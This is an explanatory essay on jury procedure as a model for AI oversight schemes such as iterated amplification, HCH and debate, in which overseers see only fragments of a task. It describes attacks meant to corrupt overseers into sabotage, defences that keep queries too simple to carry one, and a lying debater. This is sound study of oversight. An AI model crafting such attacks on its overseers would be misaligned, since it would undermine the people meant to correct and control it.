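# Juries as a model for AI overseers who see only part of the task

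## Jurors and AI overseers: two limited roles

A jury is a group of ordinary citizens who decide the disputed facts of a court case. Its members need no legal training. They answer the question the judge puts to them, using only the evidence the judge lets them hear, and they take the law from the judge. Some researchers who study how to supervise artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed a role for people much like a juror's, called an overseer. An overseer is a person, or a model that imitates one, whose answers direct, train or check an AI system. The researchers' schemes break a large task into small questions, and each overseer works with partial context, meaning they see only a fragment of the task.

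The AI schemes date from the 2010s and have a short experimental record. Courts have relied on juries for centuries, and psychologists have spent decades studying how jurors behave. Juries therefore provide far more evidence than AI experiments do about whether people can do good work with narrow questions and restricted information.

### How judge and jury divide the work

Juries exist mainly in common-law countries such as the United States, England, Canada and Australia. Courts summon citizens at random, usually from electoral rolls or other public lists. In the United States the judge, and often the lawyers, then question the candidates and dismiss anyone with a tie to the parties or an evident bias. Each side may also strike a limited number without giving a reason. A criminal jury has twelve members in England and in American federal courts, while a federal civil jury in the United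 States may have as few as six. The jurors listen to the trial and deliberate in private. In most cases they return a general verdict, which is a single overall answer such as guilty or not guilty, given without reasons.

In a murder trial, the judge decides questions of law, such as what counts as murder, what the prosecution has to prove and which evidence the jury may hear. The fact-finder decides questions of fact, such as whether the defendant fired the gun and whether he meant to. The fact-finder is the jury or, where there is no jury, the judge. The division isn't strict, because a jury that returns a general verdict also applies the law to the facts. The judge explains what murder is, and the jurors decide whether what they believe happened fits that explanation.

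The judge sees more of the case than the jury does. To rule on a disputed confession, the judge has to know what is in it, and the lawyers usually argue the point while the jury is out of the room. If the judge excludes the confession, the jurors should never learn that it exists. If a witness mentions it anyway, the judge tells them to disregard it. Jurors may not investigate on their own or read about the case in the press, and in most American criminal trials nobody tells them what sentence a guilty verdict would bring. Within those limits, they hear the whole case, from the opening statements to the closing speeches.

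### Splitting a task: iterated amplification and HCH

Developers often train AI systems on human judgement, by having people demonstrate a task or rate the system's attempts. This fails when nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a transit system. A person comparing two designs may judge badly, and building one to see how it performs takes about ten years per data point.

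Their remedy is decomposition, which means splitting a task into sub-questions that different people or systems can answer separately. For the two transit designs, part of the split looks like this:

- Which design is better overall?
  - Which is more useful to the city?
    - Which routes or groups of users does each serve well or badly?
    - How often will each be delayed or out of service?
  - Which costs less in total?
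    - What will construction cost?
      - Which comparable projects exist, and what did they cost?
      - How does this project differ from them?
    - What will maintenance cost over time?
  - What could go wrong with each?

Someone at the bottom of this tree might see only a request for the cost of a tram line in another city. They need not know that two designs are competing, or where. Their answer goes to whoever is estimating construction costs, whose estimate goes to whoever is comparing total costs, and so on to the top. Someone higher up also has to decide how to weigh extra delay against money, and Christiano and colleagues wanted the AI to learn such value judgements along with the facts.

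Iterated amplification turns such a tree into a training method. It starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X. H receives a question, breaks it into helpful sub-questions, gives these to copies of X, and uses the replies to write an answer. X is then trained to produce H's answers in one step. At first X's replies are noise, so H can answer only easy questions. Once X has learned to answer those, H can use it for the easy parts of harder questions, and X then learns to answer the harder ones too. At each stage, X learns from H working with copies of X, a team slightly more capable than X alone. The tree is used only to generate training data, so the finished model answers directly and may reason very differently from the people it learned from.

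Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a short program standing in for the human. X learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of worked answers. The experiments did not show whether people can split real tasks, as the researchers acknowledged. Researchers still list iterated amplification among the main techniques for keeping advanced AI under control, for instance in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025).

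HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised version of the same process. Paul Christiano (2018) defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* by imagining a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without limit. This tree of copies is useful only if each copy either answers his question or breaks it into easier ones. If Hugh simply passes the question along, the copies do the same forever and nobody works on it. A reader asked Christiano what a finite tree could do if it had ten levels and each copy had one day and ten queries. He guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree contains more than a billion days of work, though no copy works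 for longer than a day.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a human judge, who acts as the overseer. Both systems see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The scheme rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

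In a debate about the transit designs, one system might recommend the cheaper design. Its opponent objects that the cost estimate leaves out a tunnel. The first system replies that the tunnel is in the budget under another heading, and the judge checks that one page. Iterated amplification would work through every branch of the tree, whereas a debate follows a single path, which the debaters choose because they expect it to decide the outcome. If both debaters are skilled, the result on that path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

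Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation, in which the judge is a procedure H that can make only quick checks. If one system offers an answer x to question q, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes the check H(q, x)?", the class known as NP. If an opponent can then make any reply y, the form becomes "is there an x such that H(q, x, y) holds for every y?", which covers harder problems. If the number of turns grows with the size of the question and both sides play perfectly, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Similarly, an amateur Go player cannot evaluate a professional's move but can count the score at the end of the game.

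In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two programs, one honest and one lying, committed to different digits and took turns revealing pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. Human judges bring problems that a classifier does not, above all a tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested, as an intuition, that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers but would amplify the biases of judges below it.

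### Why overseers see so little

One reason to show overseers only part of a task is that training a model takes a great many answers, and people are slow and expensive compared with computers. Designers therefore want a model to learn the overseer's part and take over most of the work, and small self-contained contributions are easier to record and imitate than a week of expert reflection. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. Nobody can watch every server and router, but a person can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. *Factored Cognition*, a project of the research non-profit Ought, starts from a similar arrangement, in which a person has 15 minutes and up to 100 assistants, each of whom also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants. The saving comes from having a model imitate people, since splitting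 the work by itself makes it slower. In Ought's early trials, a reading question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least an hour or two.

The other reason is security. In *Universality and security amplification* Christiano used "attack" to mean any sequence of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Blackmail would also count. Adding more copies of the same overseer is no defence, because an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt the rest. A corrupted overseer can also pass the argument on to others.

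Christiano proposed defending against attacks by making the pieces too simple to contain one. He measured the complexity of a query Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a random process for generating queries would produce it, so long and peculiar messages score high. Let k₀ be the complexity of the simplest questions that need no further splitting, and k_A the complexity of the simplest attack that works on a single person. If k₀ is lower than k_A and the group can break every larger query down far enough, no individual ever sees an attack. Part of the protection comes from the context that a sub-question leaves out. Someone asked "When did this event happen?" cannot tell whether the question belongs to an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or one into the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano was sure that his measure of complexity was not the right one and expected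 a better one to replace it.

### High and low bandwidth

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, noticed that discussions of the scheme had been mixing up two different kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the material as time allows, and uses ordinary judgement. This overseer mainly has to want to be helpful. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether they are original queries or answers to sub-questions. It can pass on material outside the set, but without looking at it.

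The set is finite so that somebody can check it. Christiano estimated that one person working full time and writing a test query every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. Testers who deliberately search for attacks should find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so they could feasibly do the equivalent of testing 100 million (10⁸) random queries. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack and fairly unsafe at 10³⁰, but did not know where between the two the danger would begin.

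Input sets of these sizes leave an overseer with very little to read. By Saunders's conversion, a set of 10⁸ inputs can include every two-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a set of 10³⁰ can include every sequence of about seven words. Ordinary English is predictable enough to raise the range to between 10 and 38 words, so at the lower end the overseer reads one short sentence at a time.

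Such an overseer loses much of a person's skill. A bilingual person translates a French sentence well by taking in all of it, which is impossible when seeing only two words at a time. Christiano accepted this loss, provided that enough of these overseers together could still reason their way to good answers or find out where to get them. Saunders was more worried. He thought that the AI in the low-bandwidth version no longer learns to reason from humans, but instead learns reasoning that people have to work out explicitly beforehand. He also warned against assuming that confidence in one version applies to the other, since the high-bandwidth overseer makes the scheme seem natural and workable, while Christiano's hopes for its security rest mostly on the low-bandwidth one.

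### Overseers with views of their own

All of this assumes that overseers try to answer the question they are given, but an overseer may instead give whatever answer seems likely to bring about the outcome they prefer. For example, someone who dislikes trams could overstate the maintenance costs of a tram line. The definition of HCH allows this, because it specifies who responds and what help they have, but not how they respond. Christiano and colleagues counted it an advantage of their method that the copies of X are trained only to solve the problem they are given, so nobody has to manage the politics of a human organisation. But X learns from the answers of H, a person whose opinions may affect those answers.

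Christiano distinguished rare lapses from consistent ones. A group of his copies could outvote a bad one if he would turn destructive on only one day in a million, but they would all defect together if a certain situation would lead him to defect every time. A strong moral conviction about the subject of a question has the same effect as a consistent lapse. Courts face this problem in jury nullification, when a jury accepts the facts but refuses to apply the law because it thinks the result unjust. Partial context offers some protection, because a person who cannot tell which design a figure will support does not know which way to bias it.

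### The argument from precedent

The comparison with courts goes back to the original proposal for debate, in which Irving and colleagues observed that expert witnesses and lawyers already explain technical matters to juries with no knowledge of the field. They wrote that a better understanding of when legal argument leads to the truth would help in designing debates for AI.

The law of evidence makes the parallel more specific. In court, as in AI debate, two sides argue for high stakes before a human who has the final say on the facts. Parliamentary and electoral debates also have high stakes, but they place fewer limits on what speakers may say and aim less at finding the truth. American federal courts admit relevant evidence by default, with many exceptions, a good number of which exist because fact-finders are fallible. Designers of AI debate could use these exceptions as a list, compiled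 over long experience, of arguments that tend to mislead people. They could train debaters not to use such arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees the transcript. However, the rules developed for questions of guilt and liability and may not suit other subjects.

The broader argument behind this borrowing is that courts get acceptable decisions from lay people who answer narrow questions with restricted information, so AI developers can expect acceptable oversight from people in a similar position. The argument depends on five premises.

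1. *Narrowing a question loses nothing that matters.* A court must be able to separate fact from law, and an AI developer must be able to split a task, so that the separate answers add up to the right overall answer.
2. *Withholding evidence can help.* A decision-maker who sees less must, at least sometimes, decide better than one who sees everything.
3. *People follow the instructions.* Jurors have to understand the judge's directions and keep to them, even when they have heard something they should ignore or dislike where the law leads. Overseers have to answer the question as it stands.
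4. *Their answers are reliable and fair enough.* The standard is whatever the use demands, and a training process that copies each answer many times over may demand more than a single trial does.
5. *Overseers resemble jurors in the respects that matter.* Without this premise even a perfect record in the courts would give no reason for confidence in AI oversight.

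## Splitting a case into narrow questions

The first premise of the argument from precedent is that a narrow question loses nothing that matters. This is hard to check when jurors give a general verdict, because it comes without reasons. *Skidmore v. Baltimore & O.R. Co.* (1948), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, says that such a verdict doesn't show which facts the jurors found, which law they applied, or how they applied it, so nobody can discover a mistake in any of these. The decision likens the verdict to a judgment from the oracle of Delphi. Some courts therefore ask jurors narrower questions, either alongside the general verdict or instead of it.

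### Verdicts in parts

Rule 49 of the US *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* gives the judge two alternatives to a plain general verdict. Under a special verdict, the jury returns only a written finding on each issue of fact, often a yes or a no, and the judge works out who wins. The judge may instead ask for a general verdict together with written answers on some of the facts, so that the verdict can be checked against the answers. If the answers agree with one another but contradict the verdict, the judge may follow the answers and override the verdict, send the jury back to deliberate, or order a new trial. If the answers contradict one another as well as the verdict, the judge must either send the jury back or order a new trial.

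Contradictions of this kind can lead a court to throw out a judgment. In *Trejo v. Johnson & Johnson* (2017), a Californian appeal court threw out an $80 million judgment because the jury's findings were inconsistent. Advocate's *Don't let self-inflicted errors on the verdict form torpedo your verdict* uses the case as a warning to trial lawyers. A list of questions can also leave out an issue. Under Rule 49, a party who doesn't notice the omission before the jury retires loses the right to have the jury decide that issue, and the judge may decide it instead.

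American criminal courts mostly use the general verdict. In *What's So Special About General Verdicts?*, Sood traces this partly to a fear that step-by-step questions would weaken the jury's independence.

### Question lists in Europe

Several European countries routinely give criminal juries a list of questions. In Spain the judge writes yes-or-no questions about the facts, the charges and any defences. According to *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a comparison of verdict procedures, the jurors vote on each question, name the evidence they relied on, briefly explain their answer, and also vote on guilt. Russian jurors answer three basic questions about each charge: whether the act took place, whether the defendant did it, and whether he is guilty of it.

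The Belgian procedure is easiest to follow through a real case, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) sets out in full. Richard Taxquet stood trial in Liège in 2003 with seven other people for the murder of a politician and the attempted murder of the politician's partner. Belgian law required a separate question on each charge, allowed separate questions on aggravating circumstances such as premeditation, and prohibited questions that were complex or concerned points of law. The jury received 32 questions, of which four concerned Taxquet. In shortened form, they worked like this:

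| Question | Effect of "no" | Effect of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 25. Is Taxquet guilty of intentionally killing the politician, as a principal or joint principal? | Acquittal on this charge; question 26 lapses | Murder, which carries 20 to 30 years |
| 26. Was the killing premeditated? | The offence remains murder | Premeditated murder, which carries life |
| 27. Is he guilty of attempting to kill the partner, as a principal or joint principal? | Acquittal on this charge; question 28 lapses | Attempted murder |
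| 28. Was the attempt premeditated? | The offence remains attempted murder | Attempted premeditated murder |

The jury answered yes four times, which made Taxquet guilty of premeditated murder and attempted premeditated murder. The court sentenced him to 20 years.

The questions were narrower than a general verdict on the whole indictment, but question 25 still combined four kinds of involvement without having the jurors specify which they had found. A "yes" could mean that Taxquet took part in the killing himself, gave help without which it couldn't have happened, incited it through bribes, threats or scheming, or incited it through public speech or writing. The wording was also the same for all eight defendants.

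Taxquet complained that he couldn't tell why the jury had convicted him, and in 2010 the Strasbourg court unanimously agreed that his trial had been unfair. It held that the accused and the public must be able to understand a verdict, as a safeguard against arbitrary decisions, but it did not require juries to give reasons. Precise questions to the jury, the judge's directions or a right of appeal can compensate for the lack of reasons. The questions put to Taxquet's jury mentioned no specific circumstances, and he had no ordinary appeal. He could not work out which evidence had persuaded the jury, how it saw his role compared with those of the other defendants, or why it thought the killing was premeditated. It was also unclear whether the conviction rested on information from an anonymous informer whom the defence had never questioned.

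The judges contrasted this with the French trial of Maurice Papon, in which the jury answered 768 questions and the court accepted those answers as a sufficient explanation. But there is no minimum number of questions. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the court found no violation although the jury had simply answered yes to questions on guilt and premeditation. An earlier ruling in the case, summarised by the legal database Lexploria, had found that the questions, the sentencing judgment and a later appeal judgment together explained the conviction well enough.

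By the time of the *Taxquet* ruling, Belgium had changed its law to make the court and jury write down their main reasons after the verdict. One of the Strasbourg judges, Sverre Erik Jebens, doubted that such reasons would be useful if professional judges who had not taken part in the deliberations helped write them.

### Trials in stages

A judge who splits a trial limits the evidence the jury hears at each stage as well as the question it answers. American federal judges have had this power since 1938. Usually the jury first hears the evidence on liability, meaning whether the defendant is legally responsible for the harm. It hears the evidence on damages, the money owed to the plaintiff, only if it finds the defendant liable.

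In 1959 the federal court in Chicago began to encourage split trials in personal injury cases, to save time. *Bifurcation Unbound* (Gensler, 2000) describes the argument that followed. The law then denied any compensation to plaintiffs who were partly to blame for their own injuries, and juries often softened this rule by finding for the plaintiff but reducing the award. Jack Weinstein, then a law professor, objected that jurors who heard only about liability could not do this. Lewis Mayers, an early advocate of split trials, had seen that as a benefit, because juries would have to apply the law as it stood and legislators would then see how harsh the law was.

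Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan found that splitting trials in the Chicago court reduced total trial time by about 20%. Plaintiffs won or obtained a settlement during the trial in 44% of split trials, compared with 66% of single ones. Judges decided which trials to split, so some of that gap may be because they picked cases the plaintiff was likely to lose.

Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens avoided the problem in a 1990 experiment, which Gensler also reports. They played 66 six-person mock juries a four-hour recorded trial in which several plaintiffs claimed that a chemical company had polluted their surroundings and made them ill. All the juries that heard the whole case at once found for the plaintiffs, compared with 74.3% of those that heard it in stages.

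Some juries had to decide only whether the pollution had caused the illnesses. Of those that heard the entire trial, 87.5% found for the plaintiffs, compared with 25% of those that heard only the evidence on causation. When the only question was liability, 62.5% of the juries that heard only the liability evidence found for the plaintiffs, while for those that heard the entire trial Gensler gives both 87.5% and 100%. The groups were small, but the juries in each comparison answered the same question, so the difference came from the additional evidence that some of them heard. In recordings of the deliberations, juries that had heard the entire trial used the evidence about the plaintiffs' injuries to support their other conclusions, especially on causation.

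An overseer with partial context may therefore answer even a self-contained question differently from one who sees the whole task. Whether that answer is better depends on what the overseer can't see. The severity of an illness is usually weak evidence of who is responsible for it, so a jury that doesn't hear about the severity may judge responsibility more accurately. A neutral panel of professors had rated the liability evidence as moderately favourable to the plaintiffs, and a success rate of 62.5% fits that rating better than near-unanimity does. Horowitz and Bordens had no comparable reason to think 25% was the right figure for causation.

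In the same experiment, average awards were higher in split trials ($429,000) than in single trials ($274,000), so splitting a trial did not simply favour defendants. Juries with doubts about liability may have settled on a lower sum in the single trials, whereas many such juries in the split trials never reached the question of money. Juries may also have become more generous once they had formally held the company responsible. The experiment could not separate the two explanations.

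Stephan Landsman and colleagues (1998) found a similar pattern when they split off a different issue. Their mock jurors watched a case modelled on asbestos litigation. In split trials, jurors heard about punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the plaintiff, only after deciding on liability. They found the company liable 42.8% of the time, compared with 55.2% in single trials. Plaintiffs won slightly more often with a weak case in a single trial (about 48%) than with a stronger case in a split trial (45.1%). But when jurors in split trials did find the company liable, they were more likely to award punitive damages, and awarded two to four times as much. The effect on liability appeared among jurors deciding alone. When jurors deliberated in groups, the format made no difference to who won, although many more juries failed to agree in single trials.

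Splitting can also make awards more consistent. Shea Adams and Bourgeois (2006), in *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation*, ran a simulated product liability case with 59 groups of five to seven jurors. When juries considered punitive damages in a separate second stage, compensation varied less from one jury to another, and very high awards were rarer. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and listed trial structure and the choice of verdict options among the factors with consistent effects on decisions.

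### What written questions change

A special verdict changes the form of the jury's answer but not the evidence, yet it can change who wins. *Diverging Decisions?* tested this with a case in which a maid sued her former employer for defamation because he had told a potential employer that he suspected her of stealing a piece of jewellery. In the first experiment, 267 people read a summary of the case. Some gave a general verdict, with or without reasons. Others answered four questions: whether the employer had made a defamatory statement, whether it had injured her, whether he had acted with malice or reckless disregard, and whether the statement was true. The maid could win only if they answered yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth.

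People who answered the four questions were much less likely to find for the maid than people who gave a general verdict. The answers to the third question, on malice, suggest why. Only 49.3% of the 71 people with the special verdict said yes to it, which was enough to keep the maid's success rate in that group below half, although about two-thirds of all participants found for her. On the other questions, 67.6% said yes to each of the first two, and 83.1% said no to the fourth. Asking people for reasons before or after a general verdict made little difference.

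The second experiment added deliberation. In it, 220 jurors in 49 juries listened to a 75-minute trial over Zoom. Before deliberating, 48% of jurors in the special verdict group and 43% in the general verdict group favoured the employer. Afterwards, 25 of the 27 special verdict juries cleared him. Of the 22 general verdict juries, 9 cleared him, 5 found for the maid and 8 were hung. Part of the gap arose because general verdict juries had to be unanimous, whereas special verdict juries decided question by question without needing unanimity. The maid still won more often under general verdicts when hung juries are left out (5 of 14, compared with 2 of 27). That difference was statistically significant but rests on few cases.

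The direction of the effect varies across other studies. In 1990 Elizabeth Wiggins and Steven Breckler used an earlier version of the same story, with two defamation claims instead of the later study's one. They found similar liability decisions under both kinds of verdict, but higher compensation under special verdicts. Sood tested mock criminal cases in which jurors answered a sequence of questions and then gave a final verdict. The questions did not improve jurors' understanding of the law, but they produced more acquittals in one experiment. In another, about a mercy killing, the effect depended on the defendant's religion.

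Those acquittals count against the usual American view that a general verdict protects the accused. So does Sood's survey of more than 1,600 people, including judges and lawyers, in *Crumbling Conventional Wisdom on Criminal Verdict Format* (2023). Prosecutors, not defence lawyers, were the group most opposed to adding written questions to criminal verdicts.

None of these experiments had a known right answer, so they cannot show which format is more accurate. Supporters of written questions expect them to stop jurors from deciding on a general impression and then fitting the facts to it. Research by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gives some reason to expect the opposite. They found that jurors make sense of a trial by building a story, and that mock jurors who received the evidence issue by issue were less confident, and followed the weight of the evidence less closely, than those who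 received it as a narrative. Gensler argues that smaller blocks of evidence should make the story easier to build. Jurors seem to like written steps. In a survey cited in *Beyond "Guilty" or "Not Guilty"*, those who had used special verdict forms in real trials felt better informed and surer that they had decided correctly, though this does not prove that they had.

### The conjunction problem

Even if a jury answers every narrow question sensibly, someone still has to combine the answers, and the obvious method can give a strange result. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this problem prominent in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977).

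In a claim for breach of contract, the plaintiff has to prove that there was a contract and that the defendant failed to do what it required. Each element of a civil claim has to be more likely than not, meaning that its probability must exceed 0.5. Suppose that, given the evidence, each element has a probability of 0.7, and that the two are independent, so learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. Both elements pass the test, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the claim as a whole is more likely false than true. If plaintiffs win 100 cases like this one, about 51 of the verdicts will be wrong.

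The problem grows with the number of elements. If four independent elements each have a 0.7 probability of being true, the probability that all four are true is 0.24. Similarly, if the answer to a large task depends on 20 independent sub-answers, each with a 95% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time. Some tasks can tolerate wrong sub-answers, because the errors cancel out or don't affect the result.

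One reply is that the elements of a real case are rarely independent. A witness who is truthful about the contract is probably truthful about the breach too. If each element has a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how they are related. On this view, the jury should answer the second question assuming the answer to the first is yes, then multiply the two probabilities. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because with the first element at 0.7, the second must still reach about 0.72 on that assumption for the whole claim to pass.

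A stricter approach is to apply the test to the whole claim, whatever the jury thinks of its parts. The court would either add a final question about whether all the elements are true together or go back to a general verdict. But a claim then becomes harder to prove when the law divides it into more elements. For the whole claim to reach a probability of 0.5, two independent and equally probable elements would each need a probability of about 0.71, and four would each need about 0.84.

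Legal scholars Ronald Allen and Edward Cheng have argued that a jury should compare the plaintiff's account with specific alternatives. In the contract case, the plaintiff's account has a probability of 0.49. The alternatives are a contract that the defendant kept (0.21), a failure to perform without a contract (0.21), and neither (0.09). If the most probable account wins, the plaintiff wins. When the elements are independent, the plaintiff always wins under this rule if each element has a probability above 0.5, so the rule justifies the existing practice of juries that decide the elements one at a time. Critics can fairly object that the defendant still pays even though the claim is probably false.

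Kevin Clermont, another legal scholar, rejects multiplication. He treats the jury's assessment of each element as a degree of truth and combines them using fuzzy logic, in which a combined statement is as true as its least true part. Two elements at 0.7 then give 0.7, and the plaintiff wins. Ought used a similar weakest-link rule in an experiment with overseers. The rule is simple, and splitting an element in two doesn't make the claim harder to prove. However, it treats a chain of ten doubtful steps as no worse than one, so it is a poor guide to how often the conclusion will be wrong.

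### The doctrinal paradox

The conjunction problem can arise in the mind of a single juror. A different problem appears when several people vote. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified it in appeal courts, where several judges decide a case together, and it has become known as the doctrinal paradox. In the contract case, three jurors might answer as follows:

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant fail to do what it required? | Is the defendant liable? |
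|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each juror is consistent and sure. Yet a majority accepts each part of the claim, and a majority rejects the claim as a whole. If the jury gave a special verdict by majority vote, the judge would combine the two yeses and hold the defendant liable, but the same three jurors would clear him in a general verdict.

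The reverse can happen when any one of several grounds is enough, as in question 25 of the Taxquet list. Suppose one juror thinks the defendant helped the killers, another thinks he bribed them, and a third thinks he did neither. Two of the three would convict him, but the jury would acquit him if it voted on each ground separately.

In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no ordinary voting rule avoids the difficulty. No rule can work for any consistent opinions the voters might hold, count all voters equally, settle each question only by the votes on that question, treat all questions alike, and still always give a complete and consistent set of answers. A court therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions.

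People who want a decision to follow from stated reasons favour having jurors vote on each part of the case and deriving the outcome from those votes. Special verdicts follow this rule, so the jurors' own views of the outcome do not count. People who care most that a majority supports the result favour a single vote on the outcome, as in a general verdict, and accept that the group may have no agreed reasons for it. Kornhauser and Sager suggested that judges in an appeal court should vote on which method to use in each case.

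Unanimity removes the conflict, since twelve jurors who all accept both parts must all accept the whole, but it also makes a hung jury more likely. American federal civil juries must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. Many American states accept a civil verdict from nine or ten jurors out of twelve, and they differ on whether the same jurors must support every answer. If a different nine can support each answer, as few as six jurors may accept both parts of a two-part claim, and as few as three may accept all of a three-part claim. States that require the same nine throughout count only the jurors who accept the entire claim.

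Accuracy doesn't settle the choice either, because each method does better in some cases. Suppose three jurors must decide whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it, and each juror has a 70% chance of being right on each question, independently of the others. If the defendant is liable, voting on the separate questions gives the correct result 61% of the time, and voting on the whole claim does so 49% of the time. With eleven jurors, the figures are 85% and 47%, because a larger group is more reliable on each question, while each juror still has less than an even chance of getting both right. But if there was a contract and the defendant kept it, three jurors voting on the separate questions wrongly hold the defendant liable 17% of the time, compared with 11% when they vote on the whole claim. A court that worries more about wrongly holding a defendant liable than about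 wrongly clearing one therefore has a reason to prefer a general verdict, in which jurors vote on the whole claim.

Overseers at the bottom of a decomposition tree can't vote on the whole task because they never see it, so a scheme that combines their answers has to work from the parts.

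## Keeping evidence from the decision-maker

The second premise of the argument from precedent is that withholding evidence can help. The experiments on split trials showed that juries reach different conclusions when they hear less, but they rarely showed whether those conclusions were better. Courts also have exclusion rules, which keep relevant evidence from the fact-finder for the whole trial. Some of these rules are meant to make verdicts more accurate, and others make verdicts less accurate for the sake of something else that courts value.

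### Why courts exclude evidence

American federal courts admit relevant evidence by default. Under Rule 402 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), only the Constitution, a statute or another rule can exclude it. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable.

Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues or wasting time substantially outweigh its value as proof. The prejudice must be unfair because most evidence damages one side. Without that requirement, as *Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out, a confession would be among the first evidence excluded. Prejudice is unfair when it pushes jurors towards a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one. For example, a photograph of the victim's body may enrage jurors without helping them decide who the killer was. The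 drafters of Rule 403 advised judges to consider whether an instruction limiting how jurors use the evidence would be enough, and whether the party could prove the same point another way.

Two narrower rules also aim at accuracy. The rule on character evidence stops a prosecutor from arguing that because a man committed a burglary before, he is the type of person who would have committed this one. The prosecutor may still use the earlier burglary for other purposes, such as showing that both burglaries involved the same unusual method, which can help identify the burglar. The hearsay rule, which has many exceptions, restricts the use of statements made outside court to prove what they assert. If a witness repeats what a neighbour told her about the crime, the jurors can't watch the neighbour answer questions, and the lawyers can't test his memory.

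Other exclusion rules serve aims outside the trial. American courts exclude drugs found in an illegal search mainly to give the police less reason to search illegally, even though the illegality doesn't make the drugs weaker evidence. Keeping settlement offers from the jury encourages the parties to negotiate, and the privilege covering conversations between lawyers and clients lets clients speak frankly. Only the rules that aim at accuracy support the claim that people decide better with less information, so citing the whole law of evidence in favour of partial context overstates the precedent. A few exclusions serve both purposes. For example, courts exclude confessions obtained by torture because torture violates the suspect's rights and because the confession may well be false.

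### When seeing less helps

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours guilt. It is the probability of finding that evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by the probability of finding it if he is innocent. An ideal Bayesian juror starts with some odds of guilt and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each independent item. One item can mislead her, as when an honest witness is mistaken. But if more evidence takes no time, effort or money to get and consider, she never expects it to make her decision worse, because she could always ignore it.

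Real jurors may give an item the wrong weight. Suppose that guilt and innocence start out equally likely, that the other evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, and that a past conviction has a ratio of 1.5. The correct odds are 1 × 3 × 1.5, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.82. Here is what happens if the juror doesn't hear about the conviction, or hears about it and overrates it:

| | Ratio the juror uses for the conviction | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
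|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs it correctly | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.82 |
| Doesn't hear about it | none | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Overrates it greatly | 6 | 18 to 1 | 0.95 |
| Overrates it slightly | 2 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |

If a juror treats the conviction as worth 6, her estimate is too high by 0.13 when she hears about it and too low by 0.07 when she doesn't, so excluding it makes her more accurate. If she treats it as worth 2, her estimate is too high by only 0.04 when she hears about it, so excluding it makes her less accurate. Exclusion improves accuracy when she treats the conviction as worth more than about 2.6.

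But a more accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a better verdict. If jurors should convict only above 0.9, the right verdict at 0.82 is an acquittal, and excluding the evidence stops the juror who uses 6 from convicting. If the threshold were 0.8, the right verdict would be guilty, and excluding the evidence would make her wrongly acquit, even though her estimate would still be closer to the truth.

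### Jurors who save effort

Excluding evidence might help even if jurors never overrate it. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) presents a model in which jurors may reason perfectly but find evidence tiring to work through. They skip an item if the effort seems greater than the benefit. By removing an easy item, the judge can get them to study a harder, more informative one.

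In their example, a juror has to decide whether a car was travelling faster than 50 miles per hour. Before seeing any evidence, she thinks every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. She loses 100 points for a wrong decision. An easy piece of evidence takes 5 points of effort and shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20. A hard piece takes 35 points and shows whether it was between 10 and 50.

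| What the juror studies | Chance of a wrong decision | Her expected cost, including effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50 |
| Easy evidence only | 30% | 30 + 5 = 35 |
| Hard evidence only | 10% | 10 + 35 = 45 |
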